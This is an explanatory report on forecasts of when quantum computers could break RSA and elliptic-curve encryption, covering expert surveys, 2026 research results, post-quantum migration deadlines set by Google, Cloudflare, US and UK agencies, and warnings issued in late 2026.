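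In these surveys, each expert picks a range of likelihoods instead of a single number. The lower average uses the bottom of each range and the upper average uses the top, so the gap between 28% and 49% reflects the width of the ranges, not how much the experts disagreed. The experts disagreed by more than that gap. According to Yellow.com's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, half of them put the ten-year chance at roughly 50% or higher and six put it above 70%, so the others must have been well below the average. News reports can give different numbers for the same survey. Yellow.com's headline used the top of the range, while TIME apparently used the middle.

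The experts' forecasts were rising before either March paper appeared. The upper average for ten years was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*. It rose to 34% in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) and to 49% in the 2025 edition. That edition is dated 9 March 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's review, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). The March papers appeared three weeks later, so they cannot explain the jump to 49%. Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048 came out between the last two editions and may have contributed.

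The survey's 2023 edition also asked about a machine that could break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Oratomic's designs and Gidney's 2025 machine would not qualify because they would take days or longer. If the experts still used that definition in the latest edition, a slower machine could start breaking keys before the event they were forecasting.

A machine that breaks only elliptic-curve keys could too. David Shaw, chief analyst at the consultancy GQI, argues that the focus on RSA-2048 "now looks to be materially misguided", because the work of Google, Oratomic and Alice & Bob makes ECC-256 vulnerable much earlier. His criticism is fair for anyone who relies on elliptic curves, since a forecast for RSA-2048 gives them too late a date.

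Ostrovsky attributed the 2035 deadline to NIST, the US standards agency, but according to The Hacker News (2026), the government-wide target came from National Security Memorandum 10, a 2022 presidential memorandum. The target also covered national security systems, which handle classified and military information. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, all new purchases for these systems must use approved quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027.

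### Google and Cloudflare choose 2029

On 25 March 2026, several days before either paper came out, Google announced that it would secure its own systems against quantum computers by 2029. Google's researchers already knew their own result, but Ostrovsky does not report whether it influenced the company's choice of date.

Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, announced on 7 April that it was bringing its migration deadline forward to 2029. Bas Westerbaan, a researcher at the company, told Ostrovsky that the new results were "a real shock" and that Cloudflare would have to work considerably faster. He warned that if a quantum computer arrived before the switch was complete, the result could include data leaks, extortion and businesses going offline.

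The Oratomic team had briefed US officials before publishing. Dolev Bluvstein told Ostrovsky that, in his view, the world was not prepared.

### New government deadlines

President Trump's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), set earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. By the end of 2030, these systems must use post-quantum methods for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key for their messages. By the end of 2031, they must also use post-quantum digital signatures. The order leaves national security systems to separate rules. It also requires officials to propose a rule that would make certain government contractors meet the new standards by the end of 2030.

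Two days later, Russell Vought (2026) explained how agencies should carry this out in a memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. His memo allows until 2035 for the remaining systems, depending on the risk and on what products are available. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), The Record's report on the December warnings, attributes the 2035 date to Trump's order, but it comes from the memo. The Hacker News described the order as moving the government's timeline forward by four to five years, but this is true only of the priority systems, since the rest keep the old 2035 date.

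The order cites the danger of large quantum computers and the risk that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. Vought writes that "steady advancements" in the field may produce a code-breaking machine "in the coming decade". Neither singles out the March papers, so these documents don't show how much the papers influenced the dates.

In October NIST published the final version of its transition plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). After 2030 NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all currently approved key sizes, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). Organisations may still use a deprecated method but accept some risk by doing so. After 2035 NIST's standards will disallow both methods, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports.

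| Announced | By | Applies to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US government | federal systems | 2035 |
| 25 March 2026 | Google | its own systems | 2029 |
| 7 April 2026 | Cloudflare | its own systems | 2029 |
| 22 June 2026 | White House | most important federal systems, except national security systems | end of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures |
| 24 June 2026 | Office of Management and Budget | remaining federal systems, except national security systems | 2035 |
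| October 2026 | NIST | RSA and elliptic curves under its standards | deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already had a similar deadline. It wants organisations to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and it did not change that timetable in 2026.

### From fewer qubits to an earlier date

If a smaller machine can break the encryption, the expected date moves earlier even if hardware improves no faster than before. In a made-up example, the largest quantum computer has 1,000 good qubits and builders double that number every two years. A million-qubit machine is then ten doublings, or about 20 years, away. If a better design needs only 100,000 qubits, the wait falls to about 13 years.

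In this simple model, if the size of machines doubles every *T* years, an attack that needs *R* times fewer qubits becomes possible *T* × log₂*R* years sooner. A tenfold reduction equals about 3.3 doublings, which take 3.3 years if machines double in size every year and ten years if they double every three years. Two forecasters who disagree about the pace of hardware would therefore move their dates by different amounts in response to the same paper.

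Real hardware does not follow such a smooth curve. A company might go from hundreds of qubits to many thousands soon after solving a manufacturing problem. Nobody has a reliable doubling time to put into the formula.

The number of qubits is also only one requirement. Suppose builders reach 100,000 qubits in 2033 but don't get errors low enough until 2036. A new design needing only 50,000 qubits at the same error rate would not bring the machine forward. A design that needs fewer qubits but lower error rates could even delay it. Comparing Google's and Oratomic's qubit counts therefore does not show which machine will come first.

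Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 had been falling since 2012. A forecaster who had expected them to keep falling should adjust only for the unexpected part of the reduction, and so should move the date much less than one who had treated the old figure as fixed.

Estimates may also influence hardware development. A machine that looks small enough to build within a few years is easier to finance, and Oratomic's funding round in July may be an example. If the money speeds up the engineering, the paper will have shortened the wait by more than its qubit count alone implies. This is a guess about investors and engineers that can't be inferred from a resource estimate.

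Several quantum computing experts told Ostrovsky that the two papers could "significantly" shorten the time until a quantum computer can break public-key encryption, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

### What individual experts expect

Bluvstein has said that building a code-breaking machine by the end of the decade is "plausible, although not guaranteed". As Oratomic's chief executive, he benefits if others share his optimism.

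Gidney wrote in June that such machines could exist "within years", without saying how many. He put the chance above 10% but did not think it was above 50%.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier supports Google's 2029 deadline but does not expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year. He supports it because organisations benefit from being able to change their encryption easily, whatever the reason.

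These views may be closer than they sound, although the vague wording could be hiding a larger disagreement. Bluvstein gives only a date and Gidney only a probability, so someone who saw a 15% chance of a code-breaking machine by 2030 could agree with both of them, and with Schneier that it probably won't happen by then.

The consultancy Forrester makes a bolder forecast. Its report *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* says that "Q-Day", the common name for the day when quantum computers can break today's encryption, is also likely by 2030. Part of its case is that recent progress with logical qubits makes commercially useful quantum computers feasible within five years. This is weak support for the claim about encryption, because a machine could be useful for chemistry, for example, and still be far too small to break a key.

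No survey on the scale of Mosca and Piani's has yet measured how the March papers changed expert opinion. The best available evidence of a change is what organisations did, but their deadlines depend on their attitude to risk as well as their forecasts.

### Why a modest chance can justify early action

Gidney considers a chance above 10% decisive for anyone who works in security. The main reason is that an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available, which specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing the encryption protects future messages but not copies an attacker has already made.

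Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the survey, also gave his name to a simple rule for deciding when to start. A Cloud Security Alliance post on the 2024 survey (2024) sets it out with three lengths of time:

- how long the data must stay secret
- how long it will take to replace the encryption
- how long it will be before an attacker has a code-breaking machine

If the first two add up to more than the third, some data will be exposed while it is still sensitive. Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for ten years after it sends them. Records sent just before the change will still be sensitive fifteen years from now. If someone has recorded the traffic, a machine that arrives at any time in those fifteen years could decrypt some of them. The experts in Mosca and Piani's survey put the chance of a machine within fifteen years at 51% to 70%.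 The hospital should therefore start now, even if its managers are confident that no machine will exist by 2030.

Data that loses its value quickly, such as a password that its owner changes every month, gains little from protection against a machine ten years away. This is why Vought tells agencies to prioritize systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030, along with the most important systems.

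Attackers can't forge signatures with a quantum computer until one exists, so recording old signatures doesn't help them the way recording encrypted traffic does. That is a good reason to replace key establishment first, as the US deadlines do. But signatures can take longer to replace. For example, a device may check its software updates with a key built into the hardware, so its owner may have to buy a new device to change the method.

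Replacement is slow because many parts have to change. Moody and colleagues discuss network protocols, software libraries, specialised hardware, the infrastructure that certifies public keys, and the applications that use all of these. An application usually cannot switch until the libraries and protocols it relies on support the new methods. Vought's schedule for federal agencies sets aside 2026 and 2027 for finding vulnerable systems and planning, 2027 and 2028 for pilots and early replacements, and 2028 to 2030 for most of the priority systems. An organisation that waited for a clear sign of danger would still have several years of work ahead.

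Before any of that, cryptographers had to develop and test the new methods. NIST's process for choosing its standards took ten years.

Switching early has drawbacks. The new signatures are larger than the old ones, which can strain some networks, and agencies have already found older systems that would be too difficult or expensive to convert. The post-quantum methods also haven't been tested for as long as RSA has. But switching too late is worse than spending the money ten years sooner than necessary, because an organisation cannot make leaked data secret again.

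### The warnings of November and December

At the end of 2026, two unrelated developments in cryptography made the news in the same week, one about the encryption now in use and the other about the methods meant to replace it.

On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published results on lattice problems, the mathematical basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for attacking some of these problems, which requires work that grows much more slowly with key length than cryptographers had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this does not break the standards. At the key sizes they use, the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical.

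The group's cryptographers expect someone to improve the attack, but they still recommend continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve keys with far fewer resources. They also recommend using the highest security level each application can support, and they encourage hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. Vought's memo permits agencies to combine an old method with a new one but calls this an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

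On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies described these as a concern in addition to quantum computing but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin reported that it was at first unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published work.

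The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, so the announcement gives outsiders no basis for changing a forecast of when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

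A month before a 1 January deadline for national security systems, the NSA nevertheless urged their operators to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). In its guidance, the agency tells operators to remove several methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites, software companies and cryptocurrencies widely use. It does not describe these methods as broken. For systems that cannot yet switch, it suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary measure. The NSA also warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to expensive replacements.

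Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported a faster transition. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with their most critical systems.

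The British response was calmer. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that British agencies were among those calling for faster adoption, but the NCSC kept its 2030 date for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. He criticised organisations that treated the deadlines as optional because a code-breaking quantum computer "may never turn up".
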